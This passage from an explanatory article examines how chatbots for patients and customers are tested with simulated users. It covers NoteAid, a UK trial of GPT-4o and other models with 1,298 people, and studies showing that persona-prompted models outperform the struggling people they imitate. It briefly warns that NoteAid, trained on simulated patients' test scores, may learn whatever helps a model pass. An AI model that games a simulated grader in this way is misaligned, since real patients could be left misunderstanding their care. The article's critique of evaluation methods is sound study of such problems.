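The third study did use human participants, with students playing the patients. For *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (2025), Jang, Tran and colleagues built NoteAid, a small chatbot that discusses a patient's hospital notes with them. Thirteen students each chatted by text with an educator for 15 minutes, then took a test on notes they had not seen.

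| Educator | Students | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| Non-expert | 5 | 0.650 |
| NoteAid | 4 | 0.719 |
| Expert | 4 | 0.750 |

The ranking of the groups is encouraging, but the groups were too small for a significance test, and one expert taught everyone in the expert group. Each test had five to ten questions, so NoteAid's lead over the non-experts was less than one question per student. University students are also among the people least likely to need such a chatbot.

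The researchers trained NoteAid by rewarding it when simulated patients did well on a test, so it learned whatever helps a language model to pass. Some of what it learned, such as giving shorter and simpler answers, probably helps people too. But if simulated patients understand things that real ones don't, this kind of training could teach a chatbot to move on before a real patient has understood. The three studies also share several authors, so they aren't independent evidence that the approach works.

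### When real people take part

A much larger experiment shows how misleading a test without people can be. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Medicine*) reports a trial in which 1,298 people in the UK read descriptions of everyday medical problems. They had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a health website.

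| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model were no better at choosing what to do than people who didn't, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition.

Information got lost in two places. First, people often left out important symptoms. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely. As a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Second, many people who were shown a correct answer didn't use it. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of which were correct, and people were barely better than chance at picking the correct ones.

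A comprehension check might catch the second kind of loss. If the model had asked, "What are you going to do now, and why?", the answer could have revealed that the person was about to stay at home with a brain haemorrhage. But the trial didn't test any such question, so nobody knows how much of the gap it would close.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants, instructing it to play a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people did. Subtracting the same amount from every score would not have corrected for this, because the simulated patients and the real people did well at naming conditions in different scenarios.

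The trial used models from 2024, and its participants worked from a written case rather than being ill themselves. Today's models have more medical knowledge and may be better at asking about missing symptoms. But the older models' knowledge was already sufficient, since they nearly always identified the conditions correctly when given the full description.

### Why language models make poor confused customers

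Simulated users are cheap and can be run repeatedly without fatigue, so developers will keep using them. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) distinguishes two ways they can give misleading results. They may behave differently from people, and the automatic score may differ from how people would rate the same conversation. For comprehension-checking, the difference in behaviour looks like the bigger problem.

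*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people recruited in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Both groups made the same requests of a shop's AI agent, such as returning an order. Simulated users asked a question in 18.8% of their turns, compared with 9.8% for people, and were about twice as likely to use polite phrases. An agent that relies on questions to spot confusion will therefore spot it more easily in a simulation than with real people.

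Simulated users also made fewer mistakes than real ones. In the failed conversations they examined, the researchers blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with human users but only 40% of those with simulated users. Real users were vaguer, misunderstood more and did only part of what the task required. A test of comprehension-checking needs to include these problems.

An agent's score also depends on which model simulates the user. The same agent succeeded on 67% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 76% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a developer could raise an agent's score by nine points by changing only the simulated user.

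The simulation was also less accurate for some people than for others. The table covers American participants. Its last column gives the average difference between the agent's success rate with people and with simulated users, across tasks of varying difficulty.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average error of the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
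| Speakers of African American English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

Among people under 35, the error was as large for Indian participants as for speakers of African American English. Everyone in the study described themselves as at least proficient in English, so the simulation would presumably be even less accurate for someone with limited proficiency.

Telling a model to play someone who struggles doesn't solve this. In *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation*, Panda (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 take a chart-reading test while playing people with low, medium or high ability. People average about 65% on this test. The model scored 75% both as a person who rarely sees charts and as one who works with them professionally, and 69% without a persona. Given a written description instead of the picture, the low-ability persona scored 98%. Panda advises against using such personas to assess accessibility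 for people with visual or cognitive impairments.

*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) found much the same result for reading comprehension. In the study, 2,359 Norwegian schoolchildren aged 8 to 11 answered questions about short texts and got 69% right. Six language models, each told to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who might make mistakes, got between 96% and 99%. The spread of the children's scores was closer to that of random guessing than to that of any model. The researchers narrowed the gap by limiting how many facts from the text the model could keep before it answered. The same idea would suit a simulated customer, who could lose access to most of the call before someone asks her about it.

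Conversation makes it harder for a model to stay ignorant. 
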